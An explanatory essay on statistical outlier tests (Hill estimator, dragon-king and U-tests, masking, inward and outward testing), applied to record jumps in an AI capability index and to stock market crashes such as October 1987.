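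With that jump in the sample, α̂ is 1.5, and the largest of ten draws would reach 10 points 27 percent of the time. Without it, the other nine jumps give an α̂ of 2.07, and the chance falls to 8 percent. With a cut-off of 0.1, the analyst would call the jump ordinary in the first case and an outlier in the second. The verdict changes because including the jump makes the estimated tail heavier, and a heavier tail makes a jump of that size more likely.

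Excluding the jump also biases the estimate, though it may seem more cautious. Removing the largest of ten draws always leaves too few big values, even when all ten are ordinary. The logarithms of the other nine are on average 21 percent smaller than those of a complete sample, so the estimate of α comes out more than a quarter too high.

Statisticians have a correction for this, which they use when they know that an observation exceeded some value but not by how much. The analyst keeps the nine smaller jumps and treats the tenth as at least as large as the ninth. The estimate is then nine divided by the sum of the nine logarithms plus the largest of them again:

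α̂ = 9 / (4.36 + 1.22) = 1.61.

The chance of a 10-point maximum is now 22 percent, much closer to the answer with the jump included. This is the right estimate to use in a p-value, because a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the jump was ordinary, so the jump has to count as one of the ten. Plain exclusion is right only if the analyst has separate grounds for thinking that the jump came from a different process, and those grounds then provide most of the evidence for a regime change.

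In large samples the problem is much smaller. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, leave out the largest 1 percent of observations and fit a power law to the next 9 percent. For the catastrophe insurance claims mentioned above, this gave a tail index of 0.97, about half the value an earlier study got by fitting all the claims from the 1990s. Because the index was lower, the two largest losses no longer counted as outliers. However, the rule needs hundreds of observations, so it can't be used on 17 jumps, where 1 percent is less than one jump.

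### What the ECI jumps allow

The table gives the tail index α for thresholds of one and two points, with and without the two largest ECI jumps (6.64 points for o1-mini and 6.03 for o1). The last row still counts both jumps but assumes only that each is at least as large as the third-largest. Each p-value is the chance that the largest jump above the threshold would reach 6.64 points if the estimated α were exactly right.

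| Jumps used for the estimate | α above 1 point | p-value | α above 2 points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.24 | 0.73 | 2.19 | 0.45 |
| Without o1-mini | 1.40 | 0.61 | 2.85 | 0.23 |
| Without o1-mini and o1 | 1.62 | 0.46 | 4.43 | 0.04 |
| Both treated as "at least 3.16 points" | 1.21 | 0.75 | 2.64 | 0.29 |

Only one of the eight p-values would count as evidence of an outlier, and it comes from the estimate with the strongest bias towards a thin tail. That estimate is based on six jumps, all between 2.01 and 3.16 points. Its 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 to 8.6, over which the p-value falls from 0.7 to 0.0003.

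There is still a reasonable argument for leaving both jumps out. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off gain as well as a faster trend, and o1-mini and o1 were the first such models to set records. Someone who accepts that finding should estimate the size of ordinary jumps from the other 15 jumps. But this argument rests on the break in the trend and on what is known about how those models work, with little added support from the tail of the jump distribution.

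Forecasting a jump larger than any so far is harder still, because distributions that give similar results for past jumps give different probabilities for larger ones. Four ways of fitting the full set of jumps all make o1-mini's gain look ordinary, with p-values between 0.45 and 0.73. But they give very different chances that the next 17 jumps will include one of at least 12 points, almost twice the record.

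| Distribution fitted to past jumps | Chance of a jump of 12 points or more among the next 17 |
|---|---|
| Exponential, all 17 jumps | 6 percent |
| Lognormal, all 17 jumps | 15 percent |
| Pareto, above 2 points | 15 percent |
| Pareto, above 1 point | 45 percent |

These figures do not even include the uncertainty in each fit. Under the exponential, a 12-point jump would be very surprising, but under the Pareto with the lower threshold it would be nearly as likely as not.

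### What other fields suggest

When a series is this short, we can look at similar quantities with longer records, such as patents, since researchers have data on many thousands of them. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004) applied the Hill estimator to several collections of patents and found a tail index of around 0.7 for financial returns and between 3 and 5 for citations by later patents. With an index of 0.7, a handful of patents account for much of the total value in any sample.

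So the tail of innovation depends on how one measures an innovation, and researchers also disagree about its shape. Silverberg and Verspagen thought the distributions looked lognormal overall but had Pareto tails. *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories* (Sanditov, 2005) reports that Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel had earlier surveyed what German patents were worth to their holders and found that a lognormal fitted even the tail best.

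None of these indices can be applied directly to the ECI. Patent values are in money, while the ECI is roughly logarithmic, and taking logarithms turns a Pareto tail into a thin one. Using 0.7 in a Pareto formula for ECI points therefore assumes far more extreme jumps than the patent data support. An index may also change over time. Silverberg and Verspagen found that the indices for citations stayed roughly constant, but those of financial markets shift.

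Research on training algorithms is closer to the subject, and it measures gains as multiples, which convert easily to a logarithmic scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied which innovations made language model training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes had little effect. A newer activation function (the formula applied inside each artificial neuron) reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.17, a better way of encoding word order reduced it by 1.44, and a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model during training, reduced it by 1.67.

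They then trained models of several sizes and extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, where they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of 352. A better split of the computing budget between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else together about 2.6. These factors equal 8.5, 1.9 and 1.4 doublings, so the Transformer supplied 72 percent of the gain even on a logarithmic scale.

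That is some evidence for a heavy tail in units like those of the ECI, but it is circular in the same way as the jump table. The tail looks very heavy if the sample includes the Transformer, but the other gains are all modest. The total is also uncertain, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25 percent, the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, although the two largest innovations still accounted for most of it.

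A large innovation also need not produce an equally large jump at the frontier. The Transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for the budgets of 2017, so part of the later 352-fold gain arrived gradually as developers used more computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic gains favoured large budgets but suggests this may be because developers were scaling up and looking for methods that worked at scale. If so, the concentration of gains may partly reflect what developers were searching for, and could change if their priorities did.

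Older evidence from other kinds of software suggests smaller jumps. Katja Grace studied decades of progress in areas such as chess programs and physics simulations, and concluded in 2013 that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites her work and repeats her warning that the estimates took a lot of judgement and probably favoured areas where progress was fast.

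There appears to be no published estimate of the tail index of AI capability jumps. The closest thing is Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for the next record-setting model. For a model released on 9 June 2026, it runs from 158.9 to 166.9 ECI points, around a trend value of about 162. Epoch fits the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the scatter of past record holders around each line. The interval is useful for judging a model's trend surplus, but Epoch assumes that the scatter follows a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution. The implied chance of a very large surplus depends mainly on that assumption.

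## Testing whether the largest jump is too large

A record jump usually attracts attention because it is so much larger than the runner-up. Under a Pareto distribution, the probability that the largest value in a sample is more than r times the second largest is

P(X₁/X₂ > r) = r^(−α),

where X₁ and X₂ are the two largest values. The formula holds for any sample size. Suppose the second-largest jump is 3.4 points. The largest is then an ordinary draw that happened to land above 3.4, and a Pareto variable that exceeds some level exceeds r times that level with probability r^(−α), however many smaller jumps there are.

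In the ten-jump example above, the largest jump was 10 points and the next was 3.4, a ratio of 2.9. With α = 1.5, about 20 percent of ordinary samples have a ratio at least that high, so the jump is not unusual.

The test's weakness is that its result depends on α, and the ten jumps are consistent with values from about 0.7 to 2.6. As α rises over that range, the chance that the largest jump is at least three times the second largest falls from about 45 percent to 6 percent. To get a p-value below 0.1 at α = 1.5, the largest jump would have to be 4.6 times the second largest. The required ratio is about 24 at the low end of the range and 2.5 at the high end.

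### The dragon-king test

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, removed the need to know α. Their dragon-king test compares the gaps at the top of the ranking with the gaps further down:

1. If the tail is supposed to be Pareto, divide each jump by the threshold and take the logarithm. If it is supposed to be exponential, subtract the threshold instead. Rank the results from the largest, x₁, to the smallest, xₙ.
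2. Multiply the gap between each value and the next by its rank: zₖ = k(xₖ − xₖ₊₁). For the smallest value, zₙ = n·xₙ.
3. Choose the number of suspects, r, and divide the average of the first r weighted gaps by the average of the rest.

The weights are there because gaps naturally widen towards the top. In a sample of exponential draws with mean m, the largest is on average m above the runner-up, the runner-up is m/2 above the third, and so on. After weighting, all the gaps follow the same exponential distribution and are independent of one another. Their unknown mean cancels in the ratio, which follows an F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom. (The 2015 version of Wheatley and Sornette prints the statistic with sums in place of averages, which gives wrong p-values if one looks them up in an F table.)

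For a single suspect there is a closed form. If T is the top gap divided by the sum of the other weighted gaps, then

P(T > t) = (1 + t)^(−(n−1)).

All the weighted gaps together add up to the sum of the x values, so the p-value is also

p = (1 − gap/total)^(n−1),

where the gap is x₁ − x₂ and the total is the sum of all n values. This takes a minute on a pocket calculator.

Using the logarithms of the ten jumps, the gap between the largest two is ln(10/3.4) = 1.08 and the total is 6.66, so p = (1 − 0.162)^9 = 0.20. Using the jumps themselves, measured from the threshold of one point, the gap is 6.6 and the total is 15.75, so p = 0.008. An analyst who assumes a Pareto tail would therefore call the 10-point jump ordinary, while one who assumes an exponential tail would call it an outlier with some confidence. The test no longer depends on α, but its result still depends on the assumed shape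 of the tail.

Pisarenko and Sornette tried the test on city populations, where samples are larger. For British cities, the p-value for London was above 0.1 when they compared its lead with the next two, three or four gaps, and below 0.1 when they used five or more. For Russia, they tested Moscow and Saint Petersburg together and found p-values below 0.1. They conceded that a lognormal might describe the tail of Russian cities better than a Pareto, in which case the test would not apply.

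### The ECI jumps

The two largest of the 17 ECI jumps are o1-mini's 6.64 points and o1's 6.03. The gap between them is 0.61 and the total is 36.29, so if all the jumps are exponential,

p = (1 − 0.61/36.29)^16 = 0.76.

To test the two largest jumps together, we compare the average of the first two weighted gaps with the average of the other fifteen. The first two are 0.61 and 2 × 2.87, which average 3.18, and the other fifteen average 2.00. The ratio is 1.59, and an F-distributed variable with 4 and 30 degrees of freedom exceeds that 20 percent of the time. The table repeats both calculations for higher thresholds and for a Pareto tail.

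| Jumps included | Assumed tail | p-value, largest alone | p-value, two largest together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | Exponential | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 13 above 1 point | Exponential | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 8 above 2 points | Exponential | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 13 above 1 point | Pareto | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 8 above 2 points | Pareto | 0.83 | 0.19 |

No version of the test shows the largest jump alone to be unusually large, which is unsurprising because it exceeds the second largest by only a tenth. When the two largest jumps are tested together as possible outliers, the p-value falls below 0.1 in two of the three exponential versions and in neither of the Pareto versions.

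Even those two results depend heavily on how many jumps are included. Under the exponential, the top eight jumps, measured from the ninth, give p = 0.05, while the top nine, measured from the tenth, give p = 0.19. The tenth jump (1.20 points) is well below the ninth (1.96 points), so including one more jump makes the ordinary ones look much more spread out.

Analysts can usually find some sample size that gives a low p-value, so Wheatley and Sornette suggest repeating the test on fewer and fewer of the largest jumps, and trusting the result only after several rejections in a row. For samples of ten to a hundred, their rough rule is n/10 rejections in a row, or about two here. The exponential version of the test meets this rule, with p-values of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.05 for the top eight, seven and six jumps. The Pareto version gives 0.21, 0.26 and 0.14, so it fails.

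Another problem with the low p-values is that the F distribution assumes the analyst fixed the number of suspected outliers in advance. The obvious reason for choosing two here is the wide gap below the second-largest jump. An analyst who chooses the number after seeing the widest gap will raise false alarms more often than the stated rate.

With a cut-off of 0.1, the test would flag the next record jump on its own only if the jump were at least about 13 points, assuming all jumps are exponentially distributed. That threshold rises to about 34 points with a Pareto tail above two points, and to about 73 with a Pareto tail above one point. The frontier's whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 was 36 points, so with the heaviest of these tails the test would not flag any plausible jump.

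### Masking and swamping

In the table, o1's jump makes o1-mini's look less unusual. If we delete o1 from the eight jumps above two points and test o1-mini against the other six, the exponential p-value falls from 0.69 to 0.03. Statisticians use the term masking when a test fails to detect one outlier because others remain in the comparison sample. According to documentation from NIST, the US standards agency, masking can happen whenever an analyst tests for fewer outliers than the data contain.

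Swamping is the reverse error. An analyst who tests for too many outliers may declare an ordinary value unusual because the test grouped it with an extreme one. In the ten-jump example, a test for two outliers under the exponential distribution would flag the 3.4-point jump only because the 10-point jump is so large. Wheatley and Sornette consider masking worse, since it can stop an analyst from finding any outliers.

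Some test statistics are more prone to either problem than others. The Dixon ratio divides the largest value by the one just below the suspected outliers, so for a single suspect it is x₁/x₂. On raw Pareto data, this is the ratio in the formula at the start of this section. *Identifying multiple outliers in heavy-tailed distributions with an application to market crashes* (Schluter and Trede, 2007) builds a test for several outliers from ratios of neighbouring values. A second-largest value close to the largest keeps x₁/x₂ small, which masks the outliers, but this test also compares the second-largest value with the third.

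The max-sum statistic divides the largest value by the sum of all of them. The runner-up's closeness matters less, but a second outlier still inflates the sum. Wheatley and Sornette therefore proposed the max-robust-sum,

T = x₁ / (xₘ₊₁ + … + xₙ),

which leaves the m largest values out of the sum, where m is the most outliers the analyst is prepared to consider. A larger m gives better protection against masking but leaves fewer values to measure the ordinary scatter. Schultze and Pawlitschko, in *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, reached a similar conclusion by another route: in the worst cases, the best results came from statistics based on the median, which a few extreme values can barely move.

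Applied to the eight ECI jumps above two points, with o1-mini as the only suspect, the four statistics give quite different answers.

| Test of the largest jump | p-value, exponential tail | p-value, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon ratio | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Dragon-king test | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Max-sum | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Max-robust-sum, m = 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Every row uses the same data and the same suspected outlier, but changing the test statistic lowers the p-value under the exponential by a factor of eight. The top two statistics depend on the gap between the largest and second-largest jumps, which is small. The max-robust-sum does not use the second-largest jump, and its p-value is just under 0.1.

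For statistics without a convenient formula, an analyst can find the p-value by simulation. The analyst draws n exponential values, calculates the statistic, repeats this many thousands of times, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the one from the real data. The mean chosen for the draws doesn't matter, because it cancels out. *Statistical Tools to Identify Dragon Kings* (Wadhwa, Kelley and colleagues, 2018) provides free software for the statistics in the table, but the software returns a p-value only for the dragon-king test.

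### The U-test

Pisarenko and Sornette's other method, the U-test, checks each value against the place it should occupy in the ranking. The analyst first estimates α with the corrected Hill estimator described earlier, which doesn't use the exact sizes of the suspects. The p-value of the k-th largest value is then the probability that at least k of n draws from the fitted distribution would reach it. If q is the chance that one draw does so, then for the largest value

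p = 1 − (1 − q)^n,

and for the second largest

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n − nq(1 − q)^(n−1).

For the eight ECI jumps above two points, the corrected α is 2.64. The largest jump, o1-mini's, has a p-value of 0.29, as in the earlier table of tail estimates, but the second largest, o1's, has a p-value of 0.07. The U-test therefore flags o1 but not o1-mini, because one jump above six points is fairly likely under this distribution and two are not. With the threshold at one point, the p-values are 0.75 and 0.44, so the test flags neither jump.

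The U-test gives every rank its own p-value, which also creates more chances of a false alarm. With a cut-off of 0.1, each rank has roughly a one-in-ten chance of looking unusual, so the chance that at least one does is higher. The plugged-in α also adds some error, which Pisarenko and Sornette expect to matter less in larger samples. In their results, the two tests sometimes disagree. The U-test barely flagged London, with a p-value of 0.098, and did not flag Moscow or Saint Petersburg, which the dragon-king test had identified as outliers.

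### Working inward or outward

All these tests require a number of suspects, and usually nobody knows the right one. Statisticians have two ways of letting the data decide.

Inward testing starts with the largest value. If the test rejects the hypothesis that this value is ordinary, the analyst removes it and tests the next largest, stopping at the first value that passes. The method is simple, and its false-alarm rate is that of the first test, because the analyst can't declare any outliers unless the largest value fails. But masking can end the search at once. For the eight ECI jumps, the max-sum test under the exponential gives the largest a p-value of 0.25, so the search stops there and finds no outliers.

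Outward testing starts with the smallest suspected outlier. The analyst sets a maximum number of outliers, say two, deletes the largest jump and tests the runner-up against the rest. If the runner-up is an outlier, so is the largest. Otherwise the analyst puts the largest back and tests it. Under the exponential distribution, o1's jump, the runner-up, has a p-value of 0.015 in the outward version of the max-sum test, so outward testing finds two outliers, whereas inward testing with the same statistic found none.

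Outward testing has less power because each step adds another chance of a false alarm and so needs a stricter cut-off. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 10 percent, two steps need a cut-off of about 0.05 each. Wheatley and Sornette needed a cut-off as low as 0.018 when they allowed up to ten outliers among fifty values. Under a Pareto tail, o1's p-value in the outward test is 0.08, which is above the stricter cut-off. The largest jump is then not flagged either, so the method finds no outliers.

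Most earlier work preferred outward testing. *Tests for Multiple Outliers in an Exponential Sample*, a simulation study of samples with two or three outliers, recommended a method that Rosner published in 1975. Wheatley and Sornette list that method among the origins of outward testing, but they wanted to rehabilitate inward testing by using the max-robust-sum, which resists masking. On the ECI jumps it only just does, giving a p-value slightly below 0.1 instead of 0.25.

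### How often the tests find a planted outlier

The detection rates of 30, 72 and 64 percent quoted earlier are for inward testing with the max-robust-sum. Wheatley and Sornette ran the same simulations for other methods and for several outliers, 5,000 times each with a 10 percent false-alarm rate. The table adds the outward max-sum test and a mixture-model test of whether adding a bell curve to an exponential improves the fit.

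| Values in sample | Planted outliers | Inward | Outward | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 15 | One near 4 | 30% | 25% | 14% |
| 15 | Three near 4 | 4% | 42% | 93% |
| 30 | None | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| 30 | One near 7 | 72% | 45% | 8% |
| 30 | Three near 5 | 8% | 72% | 96% |
| 50 | None | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| 50 | One near 7 | 64% | 30% | 9% |
| 50 | Five near 5 | 4% | 91% | 95% |

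The outlier in the smallest sample was also much smaller, so the rows for a single outlier do not isolate the effect of sample size. At least one of the fourteen ordinary draws in that sample exceeds the planted value of 4 about 23 percent of the time. With 29 ordinary draws and a planted value of 7, that chance is under 3 percent, yet inward testing still missed the outlier in more than a quarter of samples.

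Inward testing almost always misses clustered outliers. With three outliers near 5 among thirty values, it reported outliers in 8 percent of samples, fewer than when there were none. Each outlier makes the others look less unusual, and the robust sum does not help enough because no single outlier is very large. This matters for the ECI, where the two largest jumps are close together. The mixture model did best on clusters, but the experiment favours it, since the planted clusters had exactly the bell shape that the model assumes. The model also raised false alarms more often than intended. When Wheatley and Sornette scattered three outliers above the ordinary values in a sample of thirty, inward and outward testing both succeeded almost nine times in ten, and the mixture model half the time.

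A test that rejects can still give the wrong number of outliers. With one outlier among fifty values, outward testing typically reported three when it rejected, while inward testing typically reported one. In samples of fifty with no outliers, outward testing typically reported six when it falsely rejected, and inward testing typically reported one.

These figures come from the 2015 version of the study. The revised version that Sornette and Ran Wei published in the *Journal of Applied Statistics* in 2026 replaces the simulated null distributions with exact ones. Their 2024 draft still described inward testing as just as powerful as outward testing. The published article more modestly calls it a competitive alternative with substantially less masking, which fits the 2015 table better because inward testing did so badly on clusters.

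### When the assumed tail is wrong

All of these detection rates assume that the ordinary values really are exponential. To see what happens otherwise, Wheatley and Sornette replaced the exponential with a Weibull distribution, in which

P(X > x) = e^(−(x/τ)^κ).

Here τ sets the scale and κ the shape. The distribution is exponential at κ = 1, and its tail gets heavier as κ decreases. The false-alarm rates of 30 to 50 percent mentioned earlier, for three suspects in samples of thirty, occur at κ of about 0.6. At that shape, 3.5 percent of draws exceed five times the mean, compared with 0.7 percent under the exponential. In a sample of thirty, this difference amounts to about one extra large value, so it is hard to detect, and that value is the one the analyst is trying to judge.

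Checking first that the exponential fits offers limited protection. A likelihood-ratio test of the Weibull against the exponential missed the difference half the time, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions, did worse. If the true tail is instead thinner than the exponential, the tests based on sums lose power, while the Dixon and dragon-king tests gain some.

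Assuming the wrong distribution can make an ordinary value look like an outlier, even in a large sample. Janczura and Weron drew samples of 1,000 from a Pareto distribution, fitted a Weibull to the upper tail, and checked whether the fourth-largest value fell within the 95 percent band around the fit. It fell outside in 52 percent of samples, although no sample contained an outlier. When the data came from a Weibull, the rate was about 6 percent, close to the intended 5 percent.

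### Do the tests find dragon-kings that do not exist?

Riva and colleagues criticised these methods most directly. On the twelve artificial signals described earlier, the U-test and the dragon-king test wrongly flagged values that had no separate origin, as Janczura and Weron's confidence bands had done. Neighbouring points in the signals were correlated, which the tests do not account for, but Riva and colleagues report the same outcome for independent draws. They concluded that the tests are not robust enough to diagnose dragon-kings reliably.

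They also applied the tests to real data, measurements of air permeability that other researchers had taken at hundreds of points on a block of sandstone. The tests flagged extreme differences between points as too small for the fitted tail, values that Pisarenko and Sornette call negative dragon-kings. The block had no visible irregularity that could explain them, and Riva and colleagues attributed them to sampling.

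The experiment is weaker evidence against the dragon-king test than the conclusion suggests. The twelve signals have 24 tails, counting large negative and large positive values separately, so a perfectly calibrated test with a 0.1 cut-off should flag two or three. Riva and colleagues ran the dragon-king test only on the five tails where the confidence bands had already flagged the most extreme value, and three of the p-values were clearly below 0.1. The test might have flagged some of the other tails too, so these results don't show that it is well calibrated either. Measuring its false-alarm rate would require testing every tail in thousands of independent samples.

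The objection holds against a common use of such tests, in which someone picks a striking event, obtains a p-value of 0.05 and announces a new mechanism. Defenders of the approach can reply that they require more than that. Wheatley and Sornette describe a significant result as a prerequisite for investigating where an event came from, so most of the evidence for a new mechanism has to come from the investigation.

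### One heavy tail or two processes

A more basic difficulty would remain even if an analyst had unlimited data and a perfect test. Suppose that 95 percent of jumps come from ordinary improvements, with exponential sizes averaging one point, and 5 percent come from a different kind of discovery, with exponential sizes averaging six. The chance that a jump exceeds x is then

P(X > x) = 0.95e^(−x) + 0.05e^(−x/6).

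This describes two mechanisms, but it is also a formula for a single distribution with a heavier tail than that of the ordinary jumps. If that distribution is the null hypothesis, a test will find no outliers, because the distribution already includes the large jumps. Any two processes that occur in fixed proportions can be described as one distribution in the same way, so a list of sizes, however long, cannot prove that a second mechanism exists.

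The argument also runs in the other direction. Suppose every jump is exponential, but the rate differs from jump to jump and follows a gamma distribution with shape α and scale 1/s. Averaging over the rates gives

P(X > x) = (1 + x/s)^(−α),

which is the generalised Pareto distribution with a heavy tail. What looks like one heavy-tailed process can thus be a blend of countless thin-tailed ones, and "a single process" is partly a choice of description.

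Sizes can still make one description more convincing than another. Wheatley and Sornette compared nuclear plant accidents by the logarithm of the radiation released. The four largest, at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, form a separate cluster well above the others. Among the top fifteen accidents, the mixture model fit better than a plain exponential (p = 0.01) and assigned each of the four at least a 94 percent probability of belonging to the cluster. Inward testing found no outliers (p = 0.48) because the four mask one another. A single smooth tail would not normally leave such a gap, so a single distribution would need an odd bump at the top to fit the data.

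Even this example depends on how many accidents are included. With the top twenty, the mixture model's p-value rises to 0.06, and Wheatley and Sornette chose the top fifteen after seeing that the curve bends below that point. Their case for a distinct mechanism also rests partly on the idea, separate from the size evidence, that an accident becomes a runaway disaster once a release passes some threshold.

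The two descriptions give the same odds for the next large jump as long as the proportion of jumps from each process stays fixed. In the example, 2.1 percent of jumps exceed six points, and 89 percent of those come from the rarer process. If discoveries from that process later account for 20 percent of all jumps, the share above six points rises to 7.6 percent. An analyst can detect this regime change only by looking at when the jumps happened.

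None of the tests in this section uses the dates of the 17 ECI jumps, so reordering the jumps would not change any p-value. The two largest jumps were consecutive, in September and December 2024. If the order were random, the two largest of 17 would be consecutive 12 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence on its own. However, unlike the p-values based on the jumps' sizes, that probability does not depend on the shape of the tail.

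## Market crashes as a check on outlier tests

The 17 ECI jumps were too few to settle whether the largest were ordinary. A stock index has about 250 daily returns a year, and records of the Dow Jones Industrial Average go back more than a century, so markets show what outlier tests can do with plenty of data. Researchers still disagree about whether the crash of October 1987 was an outlier.

### Crashes measured from peak to trough

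The case for calling the October 1987 crash an outlier is based on drawdowns. A drawdown is the total loss from a local peak in the price to the next local low. If an index falls three days in a row and then rises, the three losses count as one drawdown. In October 1987 the Dow lost 3.8, 2.4, 4.6 and 22.6 percent on four successive trading days, for a drawdown of 30.7 percent.

Johansen and Sornette (1998), in *Stock market crashes are outliers*, counted the Dow's drawdowns from 1900 to 1994. Those below about 15 percent closely followed an exponential distribution, but the crashes of 1914, 1929 and 1987 were far larger than it predicted. Under the more cautious of their two fits, a drawdown as large as the second largest, 28.8 percent, should happen about once in 16,000 years, but the Dow had two at least that large in less than a century.

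That figure assumes the exponential holds far beyond the data used to fit it. Johansen and Sornette therefore also simulated 10,000 centuries of trading with a GARCH model, in which turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days and single-day shocks have heavy tails. Only two of those centuries contained three drawdowns above 22 percent. This is stronger evidence than the exponential fit, although they chose the 22 percent threshold knowing how large the three real crashes were.

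A larger study, *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers* (Johansen and Sornette, 2002), examined twelve stock indices, three exchange rates, gold and 29 large American companies. The Weibull formula given earlier, also called a stretched exponential, fitted about 98 percent of the drawdowns. The rest were up to three times larger than it predicted.

They then tested the largest drawdowns without assuming any distribution. They shuffled each index's daily returns 1,000 times and counted the large drawdowns in each shuffled history. Shuffling keeps every daily gain and loss but removes any tendency of losses to follow one another.

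| Index | Size of drawdown counted | Number in real record | Shuffled histories with at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | Above 18% | 5 | 1.2% |
| S&P 500 | Above 10% | 7 | 1.9% |
| Nasdaq Composite | Above 14% | 5 | 0% |
| DAX (Germany) | Above 13% | 6 | 0.1% |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | Above 14% | 4 | 26% |

The results for most other indices resemble the first four rows. The French and Italian indices had no visible outliers, perhaps because their data began only in 1990 and 1993. For 11 of the 25 individual companies they tested this way, Johansen and Sornette were less than 80 percent confident that the largest drawdowns were outliers.

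The percentages in the table are probably too low. Johansen and Sornette put each threshold where the real drawdowns began to depart from the fitted curve, which favours the real record over the shuffled ones. Shuffling also breaks up volatile periods, so a low percentage may partly reflect the ordinary clustering of volatile days. The GARCH simulation allows for that clustering, but Johansen and Sornette ran it only for the Dow.

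### October 1987 as an ordinary bad day

Gabaix, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (2006), in *Institutional Investors and Stock Market Volatility*, use daily returns to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that large returns follow a power law with a tail index of about 3, which they call the cubic law, and that the 1929 and 1987 crashes are not outliers from it. They think crashes may not need a special theory.

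The evidence for the cubic law is extensive. Twelve million fifteen-minute returns for the 1,000 largest American companies in 1994 and 1995 give a tail exponent of 3.1. Daily returns give 3.34 for the S&P 500 and just over 3 for the main Japanese and Hong Kong stock indices.

They also propose a single mechanism for returns of every size, the trades of very large investors. The volume of trades, V, has a tail index of about 1.5, and a trade moves the price roughly in proportion to the square root of its volume. A return therefore exceeds x when V exceeds a multiple of x², and the chance of that is proportional to

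(x²)^(−1.5) = x^(−3).

Other mechanisms could produce the same law. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) lists several, including herding among traders, and points out that nobody has measured how much each contributes.

A rough calculation shows how much the assumed tail matters. Johansen and Sornette's exponential fit to daily losses implies that the Dow falls by at least 4.6 percent in a day about once every six years, and by at least 22.6 percent once in 10¹⁴ years. If losses above 4.6 percent instead follow the cubic law, the larger fall is (22.6/4.6)³, or about 119, times as rare as the smaller one, so it happens about once in 700 years. The chance of at least one such fall in a century is then 13 percent, so it would not count as an outlier at a cut-off of 10 percent.

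With a tail index of 4, that chance would be 3 percent. Forty years of daily returns cannot reliably distinguish an index of 3 from one nearer 4. Gabaix and colleagues calculate in *A Theory of Large Fluctuations in Stock Market Activity* (2003) that when the true index is 3, estimates from the top 1 percent of 10,000 observations have a standard deviation of about 0.4.

### Daily returns or drawdowns

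Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit. Johansen and Sornette themselves say that the very largest daily drops are mostly not outliers. They find it abnormal that large losses came on consecutive days, a pattern that is lost when daily returns are considered without their order. So 19 October 1987 could be an ordinary draw from a heavy tail while the four-day fall it ended was an outlier.

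The unit also affects which distribution to expect. Johansen and Sornette show that if daily returns are independent and have thin tails, large drawdowns follow an exponential distribution. If daily losses are instead heavy-tailed, a very large drawdown usually consists of one very large daily loss plus some minor ones, and drawdowns have the same tail index as daily losses. When rises and falls are equally likely, a drawdown is about twice as likely as a single losing day to exceed a given very large size. If the cubic law holds, the exponential used in 1998 was the wrong standard for judging the largest drawdowns, and the calculation of 160 centuries means little. The shuffling test avoids this problem because it uses the actual daily returns.

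There was also a dispute over a third unit, daily returns adjusted for the volatility of the preceding days. Schluter and Trede, whose test for several outliers appeared in the previous section, calculated these returns for the Dow from 1977 to early 2005. They tested the two largest losses, using the top 732 observations to estimate the tail, and found no outliers.

Wheatley and Sornette reanalysed these returns and objected that the Pareto distribution fits only about the top 200 losses, so the larger sample makes the tail look heavier than it is. They also argued that the second-largest loss, from October 1989, masked Black Monday. In their fit, the tail index was 3.8 for most of the top 200 losses but 1.8 for the seven largest. They tested six suspected outliers together, got p-values of 0.04 or lower, and concluded that all six were outliers.

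Their reanalysis has its own weakness, because they chose the number of suspected outliers after looking at a plot of the data. They also found no clear cause for two of the six losses. Even with about 7,000 trading days of data, whether Black Monday counted as an outlier still depended on where the analyst set the start of the tail and how many outliers they looked for.

### Crashes within a single day

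Wheatley and Sornette also looked for outliers in price movements within the trading day. They used prices taken every 30 seconds from January 2005 to December 2011 for eleven futures contracts on American and European share indices. They counted a fall in price as a single drawdown until a rebound exceeded the previous day's standard deviation of returns. They then divided each drawdown by that standard deviation so that calm and turbulent periods could be compared.

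Inward testing with the max-robust-sum, applied to between 10 and 1,000 of the largest drawdowns in each contract, identified at least one outlier in eight contracts: the three American ones (on the S&P 500, Nasdaq and Dow Jones) and those on the main British, French, German, Spanish and Swiss indices. It identified none in the Dutch and Swedish contracts or the one on the Europe-wide STOXX.

The number of outliers was often uncertain. For the S&P 500, the test found anywhere from zero to seven, depending on how many drawdowns it included. For the Spanish index, one range of sample sizes gave seven outliers, but Wheatley and Sornette considered an estimate of one more stable.

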